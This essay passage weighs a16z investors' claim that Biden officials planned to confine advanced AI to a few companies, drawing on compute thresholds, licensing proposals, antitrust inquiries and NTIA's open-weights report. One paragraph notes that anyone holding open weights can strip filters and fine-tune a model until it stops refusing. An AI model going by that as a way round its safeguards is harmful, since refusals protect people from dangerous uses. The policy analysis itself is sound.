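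Horowitz's comments in July 2024 are the best evidence for Eth's reading. As Techdirt quotes him, Horowitz said people in the White House "know that startups aren't going to be important" and that few companies will be able to build big models. He was being sarcastic, having just remarked that these people think they know a lot. He objected that they had apparently never heard of distillation. That is a good reply to a forecast but not to a threat. It gives a reason why startups might do better than officials expect, but an official determined to keep startups out would not change his mind on learning that they could build models cheaply, and might become more determined.

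The investors could also have misunderstood an attempt at reassurance. People who wanted rules for frontier models often told startups that the rules would affect almost no one. Altman, for example, said in his interview with Weiss that safety rules for the most powerful systems "should only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others". An official might have similarly told a16z in May that the government would watch a handful of companies closely and leave everyone else alone. The founder of a small software business would find that reassuring, but an investor who wanted his startups to join that handful could have taken it to mean that the government would not let them.

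Someone who predicts a concentrated market does not necessarily want one. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a listening session on AI and competition held in January 2024. Staff from the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and three other White House bodies attended, along with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Their guests included Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies. The administration said it would apply competition policy and antitrust law to new industries as they developed. Someone who attended that session could have told investors in May, as a warning, that AI was heading towards a market of two or three companies.

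Eth's explanation fits the later tellings less well. In those, officials would not "permit" or allow AI startups, which goes beyond making a forecast. Andreessen might have added those verbs himself as he recalled the conversation in later months. But that would mean he understood the officials well enough in May and his memory changed afterwards, which is a different theory from Eth's and casts more doubt on his reliability as a witness.

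A misheard forecast could explain the claim about the number of companies, but not the exchange about physics. That exchange concerns what the government has the power to do, and a conversation about training costs would give nobody a reason to bring up secret nuclear research.

A conditional threat would explain more of the story. Suppose an official said that if AI models ever became as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the government would not let startups build them and would keep the work inside two or three closely controlled companies. That statement includes the story's small number of companies, government control, refusal to allow startups and nuclear comparison. Without the condition, it is close to what Andreessen told Rogan and Weiss. Officials had reason to be considering such controls that spring, because the advice Biden had requested on controlling weapons-related models had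 just come due.

No witness has reported such a sentence, so this remains a guess, but it matches the conditional wording of the physics exchange. It would also help explain the investors' alarm. Horowitz said in July that nobody had built anything on the way to a sentient machine. A promise to restrict AI only if it becomes dangerous is not very reassuring to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, since officials would decide when AI had become dangerous.

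Eth's choice between misunderstanding and lying therefore leaves out other explanations. The investors could have accurately reported what one official said without authorization. They could also have confused several conversations, or remembered the worst sentence and forgotten its qualifications. The least likely explanation is that the two men invented the whole story, given how early they told it.

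### What a16z said before the meetings and around that time

If officials made a threat in May 2024, Andreessen's public statements about the administration should have become harsher afterwards, and they did.

On January 30, 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Andreessen on stage at a summit a16z organised and asked him for the best and worst things about Biden's AI order. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), Andreessen says the best thing is that the order "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI", and he calls its direct instructions "quite benign". He complained that Biden had encouraged about fifteen agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways, and he expected a long period of confusion while they worked out which of them was in charge.

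Fifteen agencies getting in each other's way is nearly the opposite of a central plan to run AI through two or three companies. When Cowen asked Andreessen to name the worst thing about the order, he didn't say that the administration was helping large AI companies build a cartel, although he had been accusing those companies since 2023 of wanting one. But by July he was describing the order, which had not changed, as the foundation of an "OPEC of AI".

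An alarming meeting in May would explain the change, but so would the decision to endorse Trump, since an investor about to campaign against a president has a reason to stop calling that president's AI policy benign. The dates don't show which explanation is right, and both could be. If the meetings went as Andreessen says, they were one of the reasons for the endorsement.

Andreessen also told Cowen that people had discussed much worse ideas while the order was being prepared, some of them far more hostile to the technology. He gave no examples and did not say how he knew. If he was right, some people involved had already considered harsh measures, which makes it more likely that an official would mention one in May. But his claim also means that he came to the meetings believing the published order was the mild version, and someone who believes that is apt to take a speculative remark as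 a disclosure of the real policy.

The firm also already had a position on what the government should do. Andreessen told Cowen that officials should not regulate AI as a technology, just as they had not regulated microchips or databases. The same argument led to the exchange about mathematics a few months later. Andreessen and Horowitz had evidently practised their case before presenting it to officials, and the official's answer may have surprised them partly because friendlier audiences had not pushed back.

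An op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, which a16z republished on its website, was written closer to the time of the meetings. It responded to the Department of Homeland Security's announcement of an AI Safety and Security Board on April 29, 2024, and criticised the board for having no startup representatives among its 22 members. The smallest organisation with a seat was worth around $1 billion.

They blamed the large companies, quoting calls by Smith of Microsoft and Altman for strong controls on powerful AI, and a warning by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that nobody can take back an open model after its release. They argued that the true purpose of such regulation was to suppress open-source software and deter startups, and compared it to Microsoft's campaign against Linux, a free operating system that the company's former chief executive Steve Ballmer had called "a cancer".

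The op-ed criticizes federal regulators, but mainly for being influenced by the big companies. It asks the government to "give little tech a seat at the table", which assumes that officials might still agree. It does not mention any official telling a16z that startups were finished. Such a remark would have been a strong example for its argument, so the absence is weak evidence against Andreessen's stronger version. It is only weak evidence because the op-ed may have been written before the meetings, or publishing a private conversation may have seemed unwise while the firm was still lobbying the people involved.

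The op-ed is better evidence of what the firm feared that spring. The government had just chosen its advisers on AI and had left startups out. If an official then told Andreessen and Horowitz that the administration would work closely with the leading companies, they could already guess from the choice of advisers which companies those might be.

### Records that could check the account

Some evidence that could narrow this down is available well before 2030. The Biden White House published its visitor logs, except for sensitive meetings. An entry usually gives the visitor's name, the time and place of the appointment, and the person visited, who is sometimes only the aide who booked it. Entries for Andreessen and Horowitz could show when they met at the White House and whether they came together, and could suggest which officials or colleagues to ask. The logs don't record what anyone said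 or cover phone calls or meetings at the Commerce Department.

Raimondo's official papers at Commerce belong to the department, and anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, although the department may withhold records of internal deliberation. The public cannot request the White House papers of Zients, Sullivan and Reed until 2030. Congress can request them sooner, and so can the sitting president if he needs them for current business and cannot get the information elsewhere. Trump's White House may therefore have been able to obtain these papers since January 2025. Axios reported that Andreessen was closely involved in Trump's transition and AI policy.

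Notes of the meetings might not settle what was said. Aides tend to write down what visitors want and what somebody has promised to do next, and could easily leave out a sharp reply about nuclear physics, so its absence would prove little. A plan to confine AI to two or three companies would have left far more records, including memos setting out options, legal advice on licensing and secrecy, and arguments between agencies over which companies to choose. If a thorough search of the files turned up none of these, that would be strong evidence that there was no such plan, whatever an official told Andreessen.

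The investors themselves may hold the most useful records. They could publish their calendars for May 2024 and any emails or messages they sent about the meetings at the time. If Horowitz wrote a note that evening quoting the official's answer about mathematics, it would be stronger evidence than all the later interviews. Horowitz could also name the official, and a congressional committee could then ask him under oath whether he, or anyone with him, told the investors that the government would not permit AI startups. Sullivan recalls a friendly talk about American technology, but his account does not settle that question.

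## Did published policy confine advanced AI to a few companies?

The Biden administration published a great deal about AI between the summer of 2023 and January 2025, but no measure that would have limited AI to a few companies. During that time, officials worked closely with a small group of large companies, while others in the government worried publicly that the group was too small. Limiting AI to two or three companies would eventually have required a law, a rule or at least exclusive contracts, which are hard to keep secret.

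### Whom the reporting threshold reached

Executive Order 14110 put its main reporting line at 10^26 operations of training. Converting that number into money shows which companies could reach it.

Most American developers of large models in 2024 trained them on Nvidia's H100 chip. NVIDIA gives the chip's theoretical peak as 989 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers reported 380 to 430 trillion useful operations per second from each H100, or 38 to 43 percent of the peak, while they trained their largest model on as many as 16,384 chips. A round figure of 400 trillion, or 4 × 10^14, gives:

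10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

Using Meta's slowest or fastest speed would change the estimate only to $146 million or $129 million. The hourly price of a chip matters much more. The estimate assumes $2, near the bottom of what cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2024, and at $4 the run would cost about $280 million. Interruptions also raise the cost. Meta spent 30.84 million chip-hours on its largest model, about a sixth more than this method predicts, and with the same overrun a run at the threshold would cost about $162 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives a lower figure of around $100 million. All these figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

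Google, Microsoft and Meta could easily afford such a training run. The $6 billion that xAI raised in May 2024 would have covered about forty, and Mistral could have paid for one with roughly a third of its December 2023 funding round. A startup with $10 million could not have afforded a run that large, so it would never have had to file a report.

The Commerce Department reached a similar answer. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. The zero is a little surprising, because in January the bureau had sent a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing such models. The bureau was probably unsure whether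 any company had exceeded the thresholds yet.

That doubt was reasonable. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computation developers use, puts the best-known models of the time well below 10^26:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
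| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |

Some of these estimates are rough because Epoch AI inferred the computation from test scores when a developer published too little information. When Epoch AI checked this method, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used the method in part for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so that model may have crossed the threshold.

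The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed the reporting threshold for models was Grok-3, in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. It was developed by xAI, a company about two years old that a16z had invested in. So as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, one of the investors' own startups crossed the threshold before Google or Microsoft did. xAI had built its cluster of 100,000 H100s while Biden's order was in force, and the order did not require it to get permission. By NVIDIA's figure, those chips had a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, just under the separate reporting threshold for clusters. At the lower precision that some developers also use, the peak would be twice that, well over the threshold.

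Reporting under the proposed rule would have been a nuisance, but a company spending $140 million on a single training run could have afforded it. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau could have asked about more than the listed topics. It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

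Raising the threshold in a reporting rule exempts more companies from the rule. It does not reserve advanced AI for the few companies above the threshold, though the investors' complaint can make it sound that way.

### What happens as computing gets cheaper

A computing threshold that only the largest companies can reach in one year may be within a startup's reach a few years later. Midha (2024) made this argument for a16z in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a month after the disputed meetings. The California bill he was attacking used the same 10^26 figure. He said that "as algorithmic efficiency improves, computing costs decline", and that the threshold would soon cover many models besides those of the technology giants.

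Midha combines two trends, but *Certified Safe* (2024) explains that they have different effects. When chips deliver more computation per dollar, more companies can afford to exceed a fixed threshold. When algorithms improve, a developer needs less computation for the same ability, so a capable model can stay below the threshold. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computation, and would not have to report it. Better algorithms therefore undermine the threshold as a safety measure, but they don't by themselves subject startups to it.

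A better version of Midha's argument is that a startup competing at the frontier must do more than match a two-year-old model. Its rivals also have the better algorithms and will run them on more chips, so the startup has to keep up with their spending on computation and will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

The forecasts support him on this. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million run of 2024 would cost $70 million in 2026 and $35 million in 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range for 2030 was wide, from 61 to 528. One large company may release several of these models, so the number of companies would be smaller.

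The level of the threshold matters as much as the date. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. All the models in the table above would have exceeded it. If a future Commerce secretary had lowered the American threshold that far, it would immediately have covered developers the size of Mistral.

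In its September 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the number of covered companies to grow and said that updates to the threshold might limit the growth. The a16z writers Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, doubted that any regulator could keep pace. They also objected to thresholds based on training cost because, by their estimate, as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final run. That objection is fair against a cost threshold that counts research, but weaker against Biden's threshold, which applied to the computation in a training run. If the rest of the work costs nine times as much as the final run, a company that can afford a $140 million run has spent about $1.4 billion in total and is not a small business.

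Appenzeller and Perault proposed exempting companies based on revenue instead, citing a Texas bill with a $100 billion cutoff as one example. That cutoff would have exempted startups, but also OpenAI and Anthropic, which a16z had accused of using regulation to shut out competitors. Both companies' revenues were then far below $100 billion.

Legislators had amended the California bill to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "Obvious Nonsense" for anyone spending that much on computing to claim to be the little guy. He was right about 2024, though the investors may have been right about 2030 if nobody had changed the threshold. Biden's order would have required a startup that crossed the threshold to report to the government, whereas Andreessen says officials told him there would be no such startups.

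### Close work with the largest companies

The investors have a stronger case about the administration's choice of partners than about the threshold. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments it had negotiated with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test new models before release, let outsiders look for flaws, and guard unreleased model weights against theft. Biden's order followed three months later. It required reports on subjects the seven had already accepted, such as red-team results and the security of weights, so companies left out of the negotiations were subject to standards that their larger rivals had helped to write.

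Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including the startups Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI, and Apple joined in July 2024. Companies did not have to sign to build or sell a model. Inflection, one of the original seven, was also a startup. The field can shrink without regulation, as it did when Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

The Homeland Security board looks worse for the administration. Biden's order called for the board, and 13 of its 22 members ran companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Adobe and Cisco had seats, as did an airline, an oil company and a weapons maker. The other nine members were public officials, academics and people from civil rights and technology policy groups. a16z complained that every AI company on the board was either among the world's largest or had taken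 significant money from one that was. That was true of the leading model developers, since Microsoft had funded OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had funded Anthropic. a16z also claimed that the smallest organisation on the board was worth about $1 billion, but this can only refer to companies, because several members came from small nonprofits.

Meta, the leading American publisher of open models, also had no seat on the board, and neither did xAI or Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their best models private, both had seats. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said he had deliberately left out social media companies.

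The board advised on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports, which is why an airline and an oil company were represented. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that recommended voluntary practices to cloud companies, model developers and infrastructure operators. The board could not license a model or block a competitor. But access to government is valuable in itself, and to a startup founder the board's membership was a discouraging sign of whose advice the government wanted.

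In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. On October 24 Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI. He made the institute the industry's main point of contact for voluntary safety testing and told it to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. He also told the intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign spying on American AI companies and to help developers protect their work.

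This is the closest that published policy comes to Andreessen's "government cocoon". A few leading companies would get regular contact with security officials, warnings about spies and an advantage in learning what the government wanted. It also fits Sullivan's later talk of a new relationship between government and the companies. But the protection was against theft and sabotage, not against competitors. The figure of two was a minimum number of models to test, and testing required the companies' agreement. In the same memorandum, Biden told agencies to simplify their purchasing so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete for AI work, and to give universities and independent researchers more access to computing power. The memorandum also came five months after the meetings, so the policy it sets out may differ from what officials were considering in May.

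Chilson (2025) took a harsher view in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, telling a House subcommittee that Biden had tried to "corral the biggest players into a soft standard-setting cabal". "Soft standard-setting" reasonably describes the voluntary commitments. But the testimony adds little evidence of anything more, because Chilson's footnote for that sentence cites TechCrunch's report of Andreessen's own account.

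### Proposals to license AI developers

Licensing is the most obvious way to limit the number of AI companies, and people in Washington were discussing it. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft published a similar plan the same month. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

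A more detailed plan appeared in April 2024, a few weeks before the investors' meetings. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that developers of the most powerful models notify the government during development and obtain a licence before release. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order. Any official who followed AI policy would have known of the proposal and might have described it to visitors. An investor could easily have mistaken it for the administration's own plan.

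Licensing need not limit the number of companies, since governments license hundreds of thousands of doctors and pilots. But it does give the regulator a reason to prefer fewer applicants. *Certified Safe*, which sketches an approval system for frontier models, warns that if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, many more firms will need certificates, making approvals slower and less reliable. An overworked agency could hire more staff or raise the threshold, but it could also make approval harder to get. The investors' fear of licensing was reasonable even if nobody in government wanted a cartel.

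None of these plans became law. The administration did not send Congress a licensing bill of its own, and Biden could not have created a general licence for AI models by executive order.

In its last full week, in January 2025, the Biden administration introduced its only licence requirement for model weights. The requirement was part of the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, again used 10^26 operations to define "controlled models". A company that kept such a model's weights private needed a licence to send them to most other countries, but developers remained free to train and sell models at home. The framework did favour large cloud companies in one respect, by letting them apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies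 had to comply with most of it.

### Competition policy

Officials were meanwhile asking how to keep the AI industry from becoming too concentrated. In January 2024 Biden's economic adviser, Lael Brainard, convened a listening session on AI and competition. According to the White House, participants raised concerns about high concentration in chips, computing power, cloud storage, talent and data, and about the danger of collusion. They said the government should scrutinise partnerships and investments across the industry, and discussed using public research money and government purchasing to spread the benefits of AI more widely.

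The guest list was nearly the opposite of the Homeland Security board's. Most of the 14 outside participants were academics or worked for groups that campaign against monopolies or for stricter rules on technology. The only company represented was Yelp, which has fought Google over competition for years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and venture capital firms did not take part. The meeting is some evidence that the administration was not planning to protect a cartel, although it decided nothing and could have been held for show.

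In January 2024, as Chilson notes, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide details of their AI investments and partnerships. It was studying Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In June, The New York Times reported that the commission and the Justice Department had divided further inquiries, with the commission looking at Microsoft and OpenAI and the department at Nvidia.

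In the months around the disputed meetings, antitrust officials were questioning the companies most likely to be in any protected group. This is evidence against a plan shared by the whole government, but weaker evidence against one held only inside the White House, because the commission decides for itself whom to investigate. Chilson counts the inquiry as another example of Biden's hostility to AI, and a government can be hostile to an industry while still wanting to control it. But it is harder to see why the government would investigate the alliances behind OpenAI and Anthropic if it had already chosen those companies as its partners.

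The administration's most direct help for outsiders was the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a programme for sharing computing power that Biden had ordered. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024, and the White House said it would benefit smaller companies as well as researchers. It was tiny by the industry's standards and depended partly on gifts from Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits, which at $2 an hour would buy 10 million chip-hours, about a seventh of one training run at the reporting threshold. The pilot could help a university lab study large models, but nobody could have used it to build a rival to OpenAI. A federal task force had estimated in 2023 that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and Congress did not provide the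 money.

### Expecting, tolerating and enforcing concentration

Andreessen's account conflates three attitudes toward concentration in the AI industry. An official might expect that only a few companies will be able to build the best models, tolerate that outcome and work with whichever companies succeed, or enforce it by using state power to keep everyone else out.

The documents show that officials expected AI to be concentrated in a few companies, though in a milder form than Andreessen describes. Biden's order and Brainard's meeting both treated concentration as a danger, which makes sense only if officials thought it likely. The published estimate closest to "two or three companies" is the Commerce Department's range of zero to 15 companies, and the department expected the number to rise.

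The public record also shows that officials were quite tolerant of concentration in the AI industry. They negotiated first with the largest companies, gave them most of the industry's seats on the Homeland Security board, and signed their first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government made some efforts to counter concentration, but they were weak. The Federal Trade Commission's study ended in January 2025 with a staff report on how AI partnerships might harm competition, and the commission did not sue to undo any of them. The public record would largely support Andreessen and Horowitz if they had said only that the administration was comfortable with a few big companies and gave startups little thought.

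No rule capped the number of AI developers, and no developer needed a federal licence to train a model or release it in the United States. Eleven developers worldwide had GPT-4-level models in 2024, according to Chilson, and venture capitalists put $131.5 billion into AI startups that year. The government was plainly not closing the market during Biden's term, though these figures don't show what officials intended for a second one.

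An administration determined to confine advanced AI to a few companies would have had two main routes. It could have asked Congress for a licensing law and then granted very few licences. Or it could have tried to steer advanced chips to favoured companies under a stronger part of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct scarce materials to the uses he considers essential for national defence. Biden's reporting scheme rested on a different part of the act, which covers collecting information. To control the general market for chips, he would have had to formally find that they were scarce and critical to defence, and that defence needs could not be met any other way without serious disruption. Chipmakers and startups would have noticed at once and could have challenged him in court.

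## Did the administration plan to restrict open models?

Biden's officials considered limiting the publication of model weights but decided against it in July 2024 and again in January 2025. Both times, they left open the possibility of imposing limits later. Stopping developers from publishing weights could have protected a few large AI companies without any licensing, because many startups build on published weights.

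### Why open models are hard to regulate

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch how customers use the model, refuse dangerous requests, close accounts, fix a flaw for everyone at once, and shut the model down if it proves dangerous. The company loses that control once it publishes the weights. The fullest official account of this problem is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the study of open models that Biden had requested in his order. One of its examples is Mistral, a company in a16z's portfolio, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. A website that hosts models can take a file down, but nobody can take back the copies that people have already made.

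The safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch others. Anyone who has the weights can remove the filters, train the model a little further until it stops refusing, and share the altered version. This takes far less skill and computing power than building a model. People get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the company that runs the model can notice the method and block it.

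Governments usually let a product onto the market and recall it if it hurts people. Nobody can recall published model weights, so a restriction has to come before release, when there is the least evidence for it. NTIA acknowledged that there might be no proof of a danger until a dangerous model existed. People who favour restrictions conclude that the government must act on forecasts. Their opponents can answer that nobody can prove a future model safe either, so a government acting on forecasts alone could forbid almost any release.

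Restricting open models would also take away their benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Academics who can't afford to train a large model can study an open one. Programmers can adapt one to find security holes and fix them before an attacker finds them. NTIA also counted it as a benefit that open models take control of the market away from a few large developers, as a16z argues. Investors were not the only people making that argument. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology joined academics and other groups in urging great caution over any regulation of open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*.

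An American ban would also have had obvious gaps. Mistral, a French company, and Chinese developers also publish model weights. Some of the worst existing abuse, such as computer-generated sexual images of children, comes from image models far too small to meet the definition in Biden's order.

### a16z's letter of November 2023

In its letter to Biden, a16z presented the order as a threat to open models, although the order restricted none of them. One signatory, McNamara (2023), wrote in *Open Source AI* that the signatories thought the order's broad definitions could hold back open development, and that they asked the administration to keep talking to them.

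The complaint had some basis. Biden's definition covered models that someone could easily modify to do dangerous things, so an open model was more likely to meet it than an equally capable closed one.

The letter is now better known for its claim about whether AI models can be explained. Advocates of AI rules often call models "black boxes" because even their developers cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer. In the letter, a16z told the president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. No such advance had happened. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical article about the firm's lobbying, quotes Neel Nanda calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that tries to work out what goes on inside models.

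The signatories included the programmer John Carmack; Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta; and Tyler Cowen, who interviewed Andreessen at a16z's summit three months later. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes both remarks. It is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. According to the companion, a16z also made the same claim to the British Parliament.

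Casado of a16z repeated the claim to the United States Senate, writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (December 6, 2023) that the industry had "now solved this problem". He later conceded that this was untrue.

In his statement to the Senate, Casado argued that open software is safer because thousands of people can read the code and find its flaws. This is a good argument about ordinary programs, whose instructions a trained person can follow. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them. The argument applies to AI only if someone has found a way to make those numbers intelligible, which is why the claim that the black box problem had been solved was useful to Casado.

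Open models can be defended with a weaker claim, that published weights help researchers study and correct them. At the end of 2024, the research lab Transluce investigated why a small open model from Meta wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers found that the question activated parts of the model associated with the September 11 attacks, calendar dates and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to those two, the model answered correctly. They could do this because Meta had published the weights. But correcting this one mistake took ingenious work, more than a year after a16z had told the president that the problem of understanding how models reach their answers had been solved.

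The false claim also affects how much to trust the firm's account of the May 2024 meetings. Exaggerating a technical point in a lobbying letter is different from inventing a conversation, and Carmack's excuse suggests that some signatories were more careless than dishonest. But Casado was in a position to know better, and he made the claim to a legislature. About six months before the meetings, the firm had at least once told the government, with complete confidence, something about open models that was false and served its interests.

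Horowitz took the argument to Washington around the end of January 2024, when he met lawmakers and White House officials, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). People in the White House had therefore heard a16z's case on open models about three months before the May 2024 meetings. Horowitz told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Andreessen told Cowen at about the same time that the order's direct instructions were "quite benign". Both descriptions make sense if the partners were worried about what the study of open models would lead to.

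### The Gladstone study

Between those two visits, a study commissioned by the State Department proposed outlawing the publication of weights. The department had hired Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the government on AI risks, in late 2022 under a $250,000 contract. TIME magazine reported on the study, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024.

Gladstone recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation, and that a new federal agency set the limit. As an example, Gladstone suggested a limit just above what the leading models of the day had used. Below that limit, developers of advanced models would need the agency's permission to train and release them. Gladstone also said the government should urgently consider outlawing publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty. It compared the potential effect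 of advanced AI on global security to the arrival of nuclear weapons.

These recommendations came from a contractor, and the study carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on training above a limit. Biden never asked Congress for any such law.

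The study could still have shaped what Andreessen and Horowitz heard two months later. Three things in it resemble parts of their account: government permission to train models, an end to the free release of weights, and a comparison with nuclear weapons. An official who had read it might have described it to them as something under discussion. The investors might equally have read the coverage themselves and arrived expecting a ban. Andreessen told Douthat that it was the investors who asked how the government could ban open-source AI.

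Gladstone's plan only partly matches the investors' account. It would have made the industry harder to enter, but it would not have limited the industry to two or three companies or reserved it for existing ones. There is also no evidence that anyone mentioned the study at the meetings. The study shows that a proposal to ban publishing weights was circulating in Washington that spring. This makes the investors' alarm easier to understand, but it does not confirm what an official said.

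*AI #129* (2025) gives some support to the idea that the investors misunderstood a reassurance. Mowshowitz passed on an explanation from a private chat whose rules forbid naming the speaker. According to this explanation, someone told Andreessen that Biden's policies would affect only two or three of the biggest companies, and Andreessen took this to mean that the government would get rid of the others. The story is second-hand, and Mowshowitz adopted it mainly because every alternative seemed less sane to him.

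Even if the story is true, the assurance that a policy would affect only two or three companies would have done little to reassure investors about open models. A rule that stopped Meta from publishing weights would bind one very large company, but it would also affect every startup that had planned to build on Meta's next model. An investor could therefore leave worried even if the official was honest and the investor understood him perfectly.

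### The Commerce Department's report of July 2024

While Gladstone's proposal was getting attention, NTIA was working on the official answer. Its Federal Register request for comments that February drew 332 responses, and it also held two public events and consulted experts. It published its report on July 30, about two months after the May 2024 meetings and two weeks after Andreessen and Horowitz first described them on their podcast. At the time of the meetings, NTIA had collected its evidence but had not yet announced a conclusion.

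NTIA judged open models by their "marginal risk", the danger they add to what already exists. To pose such a risk, an open model had to be more dangerous than similar closed models, other technology such as search engines, and the open models already in circulation. The last comparison matters because a ban on a new model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous old one.

The evidence available in 2024 did not meet that test. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a person could already find on the internet. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The agency thought the added risk of hacking was unclear, partly because criminals already had effective free tools.

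NTIA then considered whether to restrict the publication of weights, monitor open models and prepare to act, or leave them alone and perhaps promote them. Restriction might keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and rival states, but it would slow research, push talent and investment abroad, and possibly violate the First Amendment, since some courts have treated open-source software as protected speech. The agency chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open models "at this time". In its announcement, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness".

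The words "at this time" were deliberate. NTIA wrote that the evidence could not show that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It wanted the government to set warning thresholds for particular dangers and to consider acting when the added risks of open models substantially outweighed their added benefits. An appendix gives a worked example, with a disclaimer that the thresholds are only illustrative. In it, a model can guide someone through making a weapon, and the response depends on how much training the person needs and how easily he can get the materials:

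| Source of the materials | Average person | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models or materials | Restrict materials |
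| Specialist supplier, light rules | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Restrict models | Restrict models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Fine-tuning" here means letting customers retrain a closed model on dangerous data. If only someone with a doctorate could use the model to make the weapon, NTIA would leave the model alone in every case. In most of the other cases, the government could choose to control the materials instead. Restricting models is the only remedy in the table when an amateur could make the weapon despite tight legal controls on the materials. "Restrict models" also covers access to closed models of the same kind, so the restriction would apply to OpenAI and its peers too. This makes it very unlikely that the

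scheme was designed to protect the large closed companies.

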